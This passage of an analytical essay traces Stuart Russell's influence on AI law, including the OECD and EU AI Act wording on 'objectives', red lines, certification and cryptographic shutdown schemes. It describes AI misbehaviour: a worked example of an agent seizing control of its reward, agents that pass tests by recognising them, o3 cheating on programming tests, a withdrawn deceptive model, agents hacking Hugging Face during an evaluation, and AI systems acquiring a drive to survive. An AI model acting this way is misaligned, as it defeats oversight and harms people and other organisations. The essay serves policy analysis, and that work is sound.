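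Some senators came close to Russell's diagnosis without reaching it. Blumenthal feared a device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". Russell argues that a machine can resist being turned off without anyone programming it to, so a law against such programming would miss the danger. Blackburn said that nobody had intended social media to harm children, but she blamed missing guardrails and the ways people had used it. Hawley asked Amodei whether Anthropic told its model not to help massive companies make a profit, since Google owned part of the firm. That is a good question about whose objectives a machine will serve, and it is closer to David Leslie's criticism of Russell than to anything in the testimony.

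Russell's favourite example came closest to affecting a bill in his exchange with Klobuchar. He told her that his group had spent three years negotiating with a large social media company for access to its data, but the company backed out at the end. When he described this to an official at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the official said that Russell was about the tenth person to report the same thing. Klobuchar already supported the bill, but his evidence probably strengthened her case for it. The bill would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to find out what the algorithms do, whether or not they accepted Russell's explanation.

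The hearing therefore looks mostly like symbolic use of research, with some conceptual use. Russell's sworn testimony is a well-documented path of influence, but the proposals for an agency and licences came before it. Blumenthal named both in his opening remarks, and Russell said that he was supporting ideas the subcommittee had already discussed. The shutdown mechanism is the best candidate for instrumental use, since Blumenthal attributed it to Russell and was considering it for legislation. Even if Congress had enacted it, part of the credit would belong to the 2018 guidelines and perhaps to Microsoft, and very little to the argument about objectives.

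The conceptual use is harder to measure. Blumenthal said that the witnesses' testimony had reinforced the public's fear of machines out of control, and he seems to have taken that fear more seriously because experts shared it. But Bengio and Amodei had given him much the same warning. His staff may have learned more from Russell's written testimony than is evident from the questions.

The senators understandably ignored the remedy, since Russell left it out of his opening statement. He promised there only that researchers would one day develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial". Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell chose the agency and the removal of systems that behave unacceptably.

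## 2019 to 2026: the word "objectives" in the legal definition of AI

In 2019 the OECD published a definition of an AI system, which lawmakers in Europe and the United States then copied. Such a definition determines which software a law covers, so people argue over single words in it. OECD officials were already revising its wording on objectives in July 2023, when no senator asked Russell about the subject. That year governments deleted one phrase about objectives and inserted another, while Russell was advising the OECD.

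### The sentence before and after

Governments adopted the first version on 22 May 2019, in the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and replaced it on 8 November 2023. Custis, Walker and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, reproduce both versions, which differ as follows:

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
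| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which now include "content" |
| What it affects | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | "varying levels of autonomy" | varying levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The 2019 version is close to a one-sentence statement of what Russell calls the standard model. One reason is that it drew on his own textbook. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the official definitions to the OECD. It traced the OECD's definition to the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the OECD's experts acknowledged as their source.

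The OECD's experts borrowed from the textbook's account of an agent. In the textbook, an "agent function" maps whatever an agent has perceived to an action. The experts described an "operational logic" that maps input from sensors to output for actuators, the parts through which a system acts. Sun and colleagues call the two definitions nearly identical and print the diagrams together to show the likeness.

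This is Russell's best-documented influence on AI law, but it is unrelated to his warning about fixed objectives. Officials who wanted an authoritative account of AI consulted the standard textbook, which he co-wrote, and adopted its standard model. The third edition came out in 2009, before he began his public campaign, and taught that model, which he now calls a mistake.

The phrase "human-defined" may not have come from the book. The experts' text, as Sun and colleagues quote it, has only "a given set of Objectives", so somebody probably added the adjective when the experts' work became a formal Recommendation. Russell isn't on the OECD's list of participants. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, led the subgroup on what AI is. Two European Commission officials were members of the expert group, which helps explain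 how the wording reached Brussels.

### Four kinds of objective

The OECD said it made the revision to keep the Recommendation technically accurate and to reflect new developments, including generative AI. It also wanted its definition to match the one the European Union was about to enact. If governments shared a definition, a company could work out what counted as AI once instead of separately in every country.

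None of this explains "explicit or implicit". For that, the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that reproduces its main points, divides objectives into four overlapping kinds:

- **Explicit and human-defined.** A developer encodes the objective directly, as in a game-playing program.
- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system has a rule to stop at red lights. The rule serves an objective, such as avoiding accidents, that appears nowhere in the system.
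- **Implicit in training data.** A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
- **Partly unknown at the start.** Some systems find out what people want by interacting with them, and so learn how to help.

Only the first kind fits the 2019 wording easily. The third is the point Russell made to the Senate about language models. The fourth describes the assistance game without the mathematics. The OECD's example is a recommender system that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to gradually narrow down each user's preferences. Russell had also connected this method to assistance games in his Senate testimony, though it is a weak example of the idea.

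The 2019 definition was a poor fit for the kind of machine Russell proposes. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), an account of his centre's work, gives the main feature of its new model as "the absence of a fixed, known objective". A lawyer reading the 2019 text strictly could have argued that a household robot still learning what its family wanted had no "given set" of objectives, and so wasn't an AI system. I doubt a court would have agreed, because people had given the robot the general aim of serving the family, but the new wording removes the difficulty.

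### Russell's part in the revision

Most of the evidence of his involvement comes from his own centre, which had an incentive to impress donors. The following year's *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists "several meetings with OECD officials to revise AI definitions" from 26 January 2023. It also records that he co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI futures and gave keynote speeches at two of its conferences that spring. The entry about definitions is the important one, because co-chairing a group on the long-term future of AI shows that officials knew and respected him, but not that he was present when they revised the definition.

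He also helped to explain the result in public. One online library lists Russell as the author of the OECD (2023) post that first explained the change, while a catalogue of government resources lists Karine Perset, who worked at the OECD, so they probably wrote it together. The post refers to the OECD as "we", and organisations don't usually ask outsiders to explain a text in their name unless they played some part in it. This suggests that Russell contributed to the definition, though he could have explained it without having chosen its wording.

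Russell's part in the EU's AI Act is harder to establish. The 2022 report covers the period when the European Commission drafted its proposal, but it says only that the centre had "advised extensively on draft regulations in the EU and US", without identifying the officials or describing the advice. An official on sabbatical from the Commission joined the centre as a visiting scholar in August 2021, but that was four months after the proposal came out, too late to explain anything in it.

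Any advice Russell gave the first drafters about objectives seems to have had little effect on the Commission's proposal. *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2025) traces the definition from the draft of 21 April 2021, which covered software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The drafters had kept the OECD's phrase unchanged, although it was the wording Russell had most reason to dislike.

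The evidence of later contact is better. The 2023 report mentions "multiple calls" with members of the European Parliament and Commission negotiators. Russell also spoke at an event on the Act where, according to the Future of Life Institute, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, wanted as few exclusions from the law as possible. Russell spoke about the proposed exemption for general-purpose systems, which concerned who should be responsible for a system with many uses, not what the system should be trying to do.

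The centre's 2023 report describes Russell as "instrumental" in getting recommender systems onto the Act's list of high-risk uses. Parliament put them on the list in its draft, but the final Act leaves them off.

### Who else wanted "human-defined" gone

Three EU institutions produced versions of the Act's definition before the OECD finished its own, and the order in which they changed the wording matters:

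| Date | Text | Phrase about objectives |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | "a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| December 2022 | EU governments' position | "a given set of objectives" |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| November 2023 | OECD's revision | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| June 2024 | Final Act | "explicit or implicit objectives" |

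The EU's governments had therefore dropped "human-defined" from their definition seven weeks before Russell's first recorded meeting with the OECD about it. Their text mentioned generative AI by name, although ChatGPT had been public for only a week. Nothing in the record suggests that Russell's book or some earlier conversation had reached them, though it is possible. An official worried about systems that learn could easily see the problem with "human-defined" without reading Russell.

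The timing allows for Russell's influence on the replacement phrase, which appeared in Parliament's text about five months after those meetings began and five months before the OECD's governments approved it. DailyAI, a trade news site, reported in November 2023 that Parliament had already agreed to follow the OECD's definition and that the OECD's committees had adjusted theirs to suit the Act. Sun and colleagues also describe influence in both directions. Members of Parliament were probably working from an OECD draft that Russell had discussed with the people drafting it, though they also spoke to him directly, and an official may have supplied the phrase to everyone involved.

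The phrase "explicit or implicit" is not distinctively Russell's, either. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who answered Russell in the *New York Times*), reads it differently in her commentary for *Lineage Entries*. She suggests that an implicit objective might be a step the system works out for itself. For example, when somebody asks for a sandwich, the system adopts the objectives of getting bread from the refrigerator and cutting it. On her reading, the overall goal is clear because a person has stated it. She also admits that the phrase is unclear and might mean something else.

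The memorandum is much more distinctive because it adds a separate category for machines that help people by finding out what those people want. Far fewer people in 2023 would have suggested this category to the OECD than would have pointed out that language models learn from data. Hardly any such machines existed outside research papers, and many of those papers came from Russell's centre. So the case for his influence is strongest for the memorandum's explanation, weaker for the phrase "explicit or implicit", and weakest for the deletion of "human-defined".

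Even without Russell, the OECD would very probably have revised its definition because of language models, since the 2019 text did not mention content and fitted ChatGPT awkwardly. But it could have added "content" and left the phrase about objectives alone. A language model does have a human-defined objective in one sense, since its developers train it to predict the next word. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics at Rutgers University, argues in *Lineage Entries* that the older wording can be read to cover generative AI. Officials would only want to change the phrase about objectives if they believed that a system's goals might differ from the ones its makers gave it, and Russell was among the people telling them this.

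### How the new words became law

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, quoted in the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), uses most of the OECD's sentence, including "for explicit or implicit objectives". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) explains that a tool outside the definition escapes much of the Act, while a company that uses an AI system for a prohibited purpose faces fines of up to 7 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. Because of these consequences, companies and others lobbied over the wording.

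The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. Law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), notes that the guidelines cover each element of the definition in turn. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly. Implicit objectives are goals that can be deduced from a system's behaviour or assumptions, and they may come from its training data or its interactions with its surroundings. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

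The guidelines also repeat the statement in the Act's preamble that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose". In the Commission's example, an office assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a department do its work. This is the closest the Act's definition comes to the King Midas problem, but the Commission is only distinguishing two legal terms. It does not suggest that a gap between objective and purpose is dangerous, or that a more capable machine would make it worse.

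The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, finished its own AI treaty at almost the same time, in the summer of 2024 (Presno Linera and Meuwese, *Regulating AI from Europe*, 2025). Article 2 uses the OECD's 2023 definition nearly word for word.

In the United States, Colorado adopted the new wording in May 2024, in a law that covers a machine-based system with "any explicit or implicit objective". Its legislators were mainly concerned with discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and credit, and the state later postponed the law. Federal law still has the old wording, which the OECD has abandoned. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI by "a given set of human-defined objectives". Presidents Biden and Trump have together used this definition in six executive orders since 2023, and in late 2025 Walker was urging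 Congress to replace it.

Copying on this scale is weak evidence of anyone's views on objectives. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft such laws, reports that they often reuse a definition wholesale even when their laws have quite different aims. Colorado's legislators could adopt "implicit objective" without any opinion on whether machines should be certain of their goals. The OECD's revision may show Russell's influence, but the later laws shouldn't count as further evidence of it.

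### What the definition asks of a machine

A company might train software to rank job applicants by showing it ten years of hiring decisions. The software learns to prefer people who resemble past recruits, though nobody told it to. Under the 2019 wording, the company's lawyers could have tried to argue that no human had defined this objective. That argument fails under the 2023 wording, which also covers objectives implicit in the data.

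The definition does not require the company to find out what the software's objective is or to change a bad one. The company may also build a machine that pursues a single formula with complete certainty, since the definition covers explicit objectives as well as implicit ones. Other parts of the Act impose duties on high-risk systems, such as human oversight, but none requires a machine to be uncertain of what people want or to act on that uncertainty.

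Russell's remedy is a proposal for how to build AI, so one could hardly expect to find it in a legal definition, which determines what the law covers. If the law had defined AI as a machine that is unsure of its objective, every fixed-objective machine would have escaped regulation, which is the opposite of what he wants. The broad definition suits his purposes better because it puts under the same rules the machine he warns against, the language model whose goals nobody knows, and the assistant he would like to replace them both.

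The word "adaptiveness" may matter more in practice. The OECD observes that a system that keeps learning after release may invalidate what its makers had established about its safety. They would need assurances about all its future versions "under all possible future data trajectories", which is much harder than testing a system that stays the same. Russell's machine has to keep learning to be safe, so the problem would apply to it in full. A household robot, for example, would be designed to keep revising its beliefs about the family after an inspector had approved it.

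### Whether every objective leads back to a person

The OECD removed "human-defined" from the definition but still maintains that an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, even when the objectives are implicit. A few paragraphs later, it accepts that the engineer may not know what those objectives are.

Both statements can be true, because people can trace a system to its maker without knowing its goals. When OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tests, it was clear which company had trained it, though no one there had written down cheating as a goal. Tracing a system this way helps a court decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't help an engineer predict what the system will do next, which is what Russell worries about. The OECD's assurance does not mean that somebody always knows a machine's goals.

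The OECD says an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human, but that link is weaker than "always" suggests. The OECD also grants that some systems develop their own objectives while pursuing the ones they were given, and sometimes set objectives for other systems. If one program writes the instructions for a second, which trains a third, a person still started the chain, but what that person asked for may explain very little about what the third program pursues.

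Margaret Mitchell thinks the OECD overcorrected when it removed "human-defined" from its definition. She argues that the change left out developers and gave AI "a kind of mystique", as though it existed apart from the people who make it. Her concern about responsibility is valid, especially as the OECD states that its definition deliberately leaves liability to others. Russell's concern is that developers may not know what objectives their systems have. A law could address both concerns by making the developer responsible for whatever objectives a system turns out to have, known or not.

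Walker proposes a compromise for the federal definition, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would restore the mention of humans and cover systems that learn. But if a goal counts as indirectly human-defined whenever a model picked it up from human writing, the phrase would cover nearly every goal a language model could have. That would include Sydney's apparent wish to break up a journalist's marriage, which few people would say anyone at Microsoft had defined.

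## 2024 to 2026: red lines, certification and what became of objective uncertainty

After 2023 Russell campaigned mostly over what the law should require of AI systems, rather than how it should define them. He usually argued that developers should have to prove a system safe before releasing it. He still recommended building machines that are uncertain of their objectives, but regulators could do nearly everything he asked without knowing about that approach.

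### A machine that behaves well in tests

In April 2024, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" at all, a stricter rule than requiring proof. Russell's four co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier compared reward functions to contracts.

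Their main example is a machine trained by reinforcement learning. People tell it to maximise its reward, but they can also withhold that reward. If the machine can plan far enough ahead, and much better than people can, it has a strong incentive to stop them from controlling the reward.

A hypothetical example shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose a machine earns a point for each task its supervisors approve, and they approve nine in ten. It could instead seize control of the scoring and award itself every point. The attempt would take effort worth 20 points and would fail one time in twenty, in which case the supervisors would shut the machine down and it would earn nothing. Over *n* tasks, the machine can expect 0.9*n* points from honest work and 0.95*n* − 20 from seizing control, so seizing control is better only if *n* is above 400. Honest work is therefore better in a trial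 of 100 tasks, by 90 points to 75, but seizing control is better in a job of 10,000 tasks, by 9,480 to 9,000.

This machine would pass the trial without deceiving anyone. A machine that knew it was in a trial and expected a longer job afterwards would have a further reason to behave. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable planners, so they want to stop developers from building such planners. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes how a dangerous agent could pass a test by recognising the test environment, or by misbehaving only after a set date or when its supervisors are not paying attention.

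The ban would need a measure of "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, and their summary calls for stringent controls on the resources that developers need. The computing power used in training is an obvious measure, but an agent can also become more capable by reasoning for longer while it runs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* therefore proposes regulating agents according to how far they operate on their own.

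The machine in the *Science* article clearly fits Russell's diagnosis, because it has a fixed objective and a reason to resist the people who set it. But read literally, the article's proposed ban would also forbid the kind of machine Russell recommends. If such a machine helped someone plan for a retirement thirty years away, and planned better than any human adviser, it too would be a capable long-term planner. Regulators could make an exception for it, but they could hardly rely on tests to do so.

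### What a red line demands

Red lines, a less drastic measure, would require developers to prove before release that a system will never do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself without permission. In September 2023, Russell called on governments around the world to set them (Fortune, 2023), three months before he recommended them to the Senate forum. By July 2024 he had added a backup to the proof. After release, a detector that nobody can remove would monitor the system for violations, and an off switch would stop the system if one occurred.

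Russell also wants the red lines to be defined clearly enough that a computer could detect a violation. He wants them to be easy to defend in public because he expects the companies to spend billions of dollars on publicity and lobbying against them. He says that while the EU was drafting its AI Act, there were several attempts to define general-purpose AI as not being AI at all.

Red lines restrict what a system does, whatever its internal design. A developer who can prove that a program will never copy itself has complied with a ban on self-replication, whether the program has a fixed objective, an uncertain one or none. This makes red lines attractive to legislators, who don't have to choose between schools of AI research. But a country could also adopt Russell's policy in full without anyone building the machines he recommends, which are uncertain of their objectives.

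Computers could enforce part of the scheme. Russell points to proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it has some property. The computer checks the proof and won't run the program if the proof fails. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the developer does the harder part, and nobody has to trust a certifying agency. Russell would perhaps also require that software not run on hardware that skips the check, to give everyone a reason to switch to hardware that performs it.

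A property such as "never writes outside its own part of the memory" is easy to state exactly, but a ban on advising terrorists on biological weapons, another of Russell's examples, is much harder to state. A chatbot might give a terrorist and a nursing student the same explanation of how to culture a bacterium, and no proof about the words alone would distinguish the two cases.

Red lines can also suffer from a version of the King Midas problem. A machine forbidden to copy itself might persuade an employee to copy it, or write a new program that does the same job. Russell's argument about omitted variables suggests that a powerful optimiser would find such gaps. A list of forbidden acts is still safer than a fixed objective, because it gives the machine nothing to maximise and isn't meant to be complete. But it works best for machines that aren't already trying to get round it, and Russell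 proposed making machines uncertain of their objectives in order to produce machines like that.

### How safe is safe enough

Russell thinks the acceptable risk should depend on the harm. He has suggested that regulators might tolerate a system impersonating a human once a month, but not a serious chance of human extinction. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he gives one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and between one in 100 million and one in a billion as an acceptable chance of extinction. By that standard, he says, AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

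The same article gives company leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google. These are not annual figures, but Pichai's 10 per cent spread evenly over a century comes to 0.1 per cent a year, which exceeds Russell's limits by exactly the factors he gives. If it is spread over ten years, those factors are ten times larger. The estimates are little more than guesses, and Amodei's concerned catastrophic harm to humanity, which need not mean extinction.

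Testing could never show that a risk is this small. To be 95 per cent confident that something happens less than once in *N* years on average, a tester has to observe the system for about 3*N* years without seeing it happen. That means three months for the impersonation standard, but 300 million years for the less strict of the two extinction standards. A developer would instead have to argue from an understanding of how the system works, as engineers do for a nuclear reactor, and nobody understands large language models well enough to do that.

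According to Russell, companies reply that they cannot comply with any rule demanding high confidence, and that China will win if governments insist on one. He answers with a parable in which the aviation industry abandons the Wright brothers' design and breeds larger and larger birds instead. When the birds are big enough to carry passengers, the regulator notices that they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and asks for proof of safety. The breeders can't supply it, so they lobby Congress to abolish the rule. Russell says the inability to prove safety is the companies' problem, because they chose a technology about which no one can make confident statements.

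The parable is unfair in one respect, since aeroplanes existed and worked, whereas assistance games were not ready to replace ChatGPT. A strict rule would therefore stop the most capable general-purpose systems for some time, with no comparable substitute. Russell's best answer is the formal oracle, the strictly logical machine he had described to the Senate. He thinks such machines would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still have enormous economic value. A government might be able to offer them as an alternative to a shutdown, but many people who use a chatbot to write emails would still consider that a shutdown.

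### Companies that cannot stop alone

In his July 2024 talk, Russell also complained that safety researchers had no international association to speak and lobby for them. He then helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held a conference with UNESCO in Paris in February 2026. There he said that AI systems' behaviour and performance in tests were producing "flashing warning signals" for policymakers. According to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026), the problems he described included agents that escape human control or plot to do so.

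By this time Russell had many allies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the 2025 campaign that Lord Clement-Jones later mentioned in Parliament, had the support of the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly. Harari argued that AI can make decisions and invent ideas by itself and may escape our control, which could be true of a machine with any kind of objective. Russell also co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) with researchers in countries including Canada, China and Israel. In October 2025 he was one of 800 people who signed a letter calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. Because so many prominent people were asking for similar things, it is very hard to tell how much Russell influenced any government.

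Earlier in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Russell blamed governments more than companies. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes his interview with the news agency AFP, in which he said that governments were committing a total dereliction of duty by letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He believed that the head of every major AI company wanted to disarm, but none could do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would fire its head.

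The Trajectory, a podcast on which Russell discussed the same race, compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. Now suppose that neither may sell a system without a certificate, and that racing ahead without one lowers a company's payoff by 4. A company that races alone then gets 1 instead of 5, and two that race get −3 each. Each company now does better by holding back, although the certificate doesn't change the machine's incentives.

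This explains why Russell puts little faith in voluntary restraint. The explanation holds only if he is right about what the executives want, and they lose nothing by saying that they would stop if everyone else did. There is a little evidence besides his own word. PC Gamer's report on the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which Russell testified, mentions the same worry at Google DeepMind about a race it couldn't leave. But Altman and Amodei, who in 2023 had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, did not sign the October 2025 letter, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. A company that would gladly stop but can't stop alone should want a general ban on superintelligence, though the two men may have had other objections to it.

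### The model that OpenAI withdrew

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell told The Information, "I think it's about time."

In the same interview, he said that perfect alignment is unattainable and that he regretted introducing the term "value alignment". He did not conclude that OpenAI should have aligned the model better. According to InternetUA's summary, he also rejected the idea of alignment as a one-off procedure after which developers can leave a system to run by itself.

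Demanding proof of safety is compatible with calling alignment unattainable, because the proof covers much less. A developer might show that a system will never break into another computer without showing that its objectives match those of its users. A system certified in this way could still misjudge what its users value, like the household robot in Russell's example that cooks the family cat.

Russell used the interview to criticise Anthropic's leaders, who had proposed slowing down the development of AI. He wanted governments to require certification before a model reaches the market, and compared models to passenger aircraft, which may not fly without long trials and a safety certificate. The comparison sits a little awkwardly with his earlier views. Two years before, he had said that researchers who did their job properly would build systems so safe by construction that they wouldn't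 need testing. He had also argued in a co-written article that tests could miss the danger in the most capable planners. Trials are a good way to assess a jet engine because it cannot recognise a trial. The machines Russell fears most might be able to, so a certificate based mainly on trials would be least reliable for them.

The withdrawal supports both sides of the older argument about whether engineers will catch bad objectives in time. OpenAI tested the model, found the fault and held the model back, as Steven Pinker would have predicted. But one of the world's leading developers had also built a deceptive system while trying to build a useful one, and we learn only about the models that tests catch. The episode shows fairly clearly how much depended on one company's judgement, since OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. Mandatory certification would take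 at least that decision away from the company.

### Locks, codes and a survival instinct

In a November 2026 interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Russell warned that chatbots learn to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He again recommended designing AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and said they should put humanity's interests before an individual user's when they lack information.

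The last part goes beyond the off-switch model, in which the robot defers to its owner because only the owner's good counts. Suppose a stranger asks an assistant how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The answer does 1 unit of good if the stranger is a student, but a million units of harm to everyone else if the stranger is making a weapon. A machine that weighs both should refuse unless the chance of a weapon is below about one in a million. Asking the stranger won't help much, since anyone making a weapon will claim to be a student. The machine's uncertainty sensibly makes it less obedient to the person asking. But the machine is also uncertain about what humanity wants, and humanity can't answer its questions, so in practice a company or a government would answer on humanity's behalf.

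Much of the interview dealt with dangers that objective uncertainty cannot reduce. Russell expected that within a year, open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and could presumably train out its uncertainty too. He suggested building a security lock into chips during manufacture, which resembles his earlier idea of hardware that checks for proofs.

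He also wanted a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he admitted would be hard to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. In one possible design, every chip would hold a key that can verify signatures but not produce them, and would stop running unless it regularly received newly signed permission to continue. A model that read everything on the chip still couldn't forge the permission, and it would gain nothing by blocking messages or moving to another chip with the same lock. Unlike the off switch in *Human Compatible*, this mechanism would have to work even on machines that would stop people from using it if they could.

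A week later, at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in New Delhi, Russell said that AI systems were picking up a survival instinct by learning from humans. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his view that this instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if the systems faced a general threat. This is a good answer to Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's argument that AI would have no survival instinct because it did not evolve, since natural selection did shape the people whose writing the machines learn to imitate.

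It is also a worse problem for his remedy. A robot that stays on only to fetch coffee will accept being switched off once it learns that nobody wants coffee, but a machine that had absorbed a drive to survive for its own sake would keep that drive whatever it learned about what people want.

Later that month Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) said that Russell's warning "rings true" and that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already crossed the line. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. A METR investigation found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents apparently broke into another company's computers because it would help with their task, which looks more like the fixed objective of Russell's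 older argument than like a survival instinct.

The attack also shows that a certificate required only before release can come too late. Breaking into other computers is one of Russell's standard examples of a red line, and these agents did it during an evaluation. The ban in the *Science* article would apply earlier, because it forbids building a dangerous machine as well as selling one.

### Asking is not the same as being unsure

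AI companies now publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anyone looking for Russell's remedy in texts of this kind has to separate it from several habits that resemble it. Suppose that someone tells an assistant to book dinner for two on Friday:

| | What the assistant does | Could it be certain of its objective? |
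|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the request | Asks which Friday | Yes. Its objective is to carry out the request, and it lacks a detail |
| Asking before acting | Asks for approval because the deposit is over £100 | Yes. It is following a rule about payments |
| Accepting correction | Cancels the booking when told to | Yes. It is following a rule about orders |
| Objective uncertainty | Notices that the person's daughter has a concert that night, and checks whether they still want dinner | Only if someone had thought to put the concert in its objective |

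A company can write the first three into a document, and all three are useful. Objective uncertainty is harder to establish from a text because it concerns why a machine asks for guidance. A document might tell a model to treat its goals as uncertain, and the model might learn to express uncertainty while its choices depended on something else.

Behaviour would be better evidence of whether a machine is uncertain about its goals or is following a rule about permission. Russell's machine should be less willing to ask as the person becomes less reliable. With the figures from the example of the box in the attic, a robot that is 90 per cent sure of its owner's wishes should ask an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time, but not one who errs 30 per cent of the time. A machine that follows a rule about permission will ask both. Researchers could test an existing model this way by varying how often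 its users make mistakes.

A developer might reasonably prefer the machine that asks both. It will sometimes annoy people and sometimes obey a foolish order, but it also stops when it is confident and wrong, whereas Russell's machine may carry on. If companies tell their models to accept correction regardless of what the models believe, they are asking for something that Russell didn't propose and that is safer in this respect.

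The idea is also hard to trace into official documents. Russell is listed as a participant in the April 2025 conference on AI in Singapore that produced the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. He could have argued for assistance games there, but his participation doesn't show that he did, or that he persuaded anyone who drafted the document.

### Midas at the keyboard

Russell's diagnosis, that fixed objectives are dangerous, has been easier to pass on than his remedy of machines uncertain of their goals. A conversation with Russell and Bengio on The Morning Brief, a podcast from India's *Economic Times*, is introduced with the question of what happens when superintelligent systems pursue "fixed objectives that don't fully capture human values". The question summarises Russell's argument, but he was a guest and probably supplied it.

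The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had commented on the Asilomar principle about value alignment in 2017, was more independent. On 5 December 2026 Live Science published *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from his book *God AI*. The extract's summary describes the danger as someone giving an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt, with potentially disastrous results.

Russell has used the name "King Midas problem" for years, so Walsh may well have got it from him, although the myth is widely known. In Live Science's summary, a user types the wrong objective, whereas in Russell's standard model the designer builds it into the machine. The summary's version is closer to the myth, in which Midas makes a wish and a more powerful god grants it. It also suits the machines of 2026, which take instructions in ordinary language from whoever is using them.

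If the trouble lies in the prompt, though, the solution is different. People could learn to write better prompts, or developers could train models to work out what a careless user meant. Neither would help with a model like o3, which cheated even when it could recognise that its users wouldn't approve.
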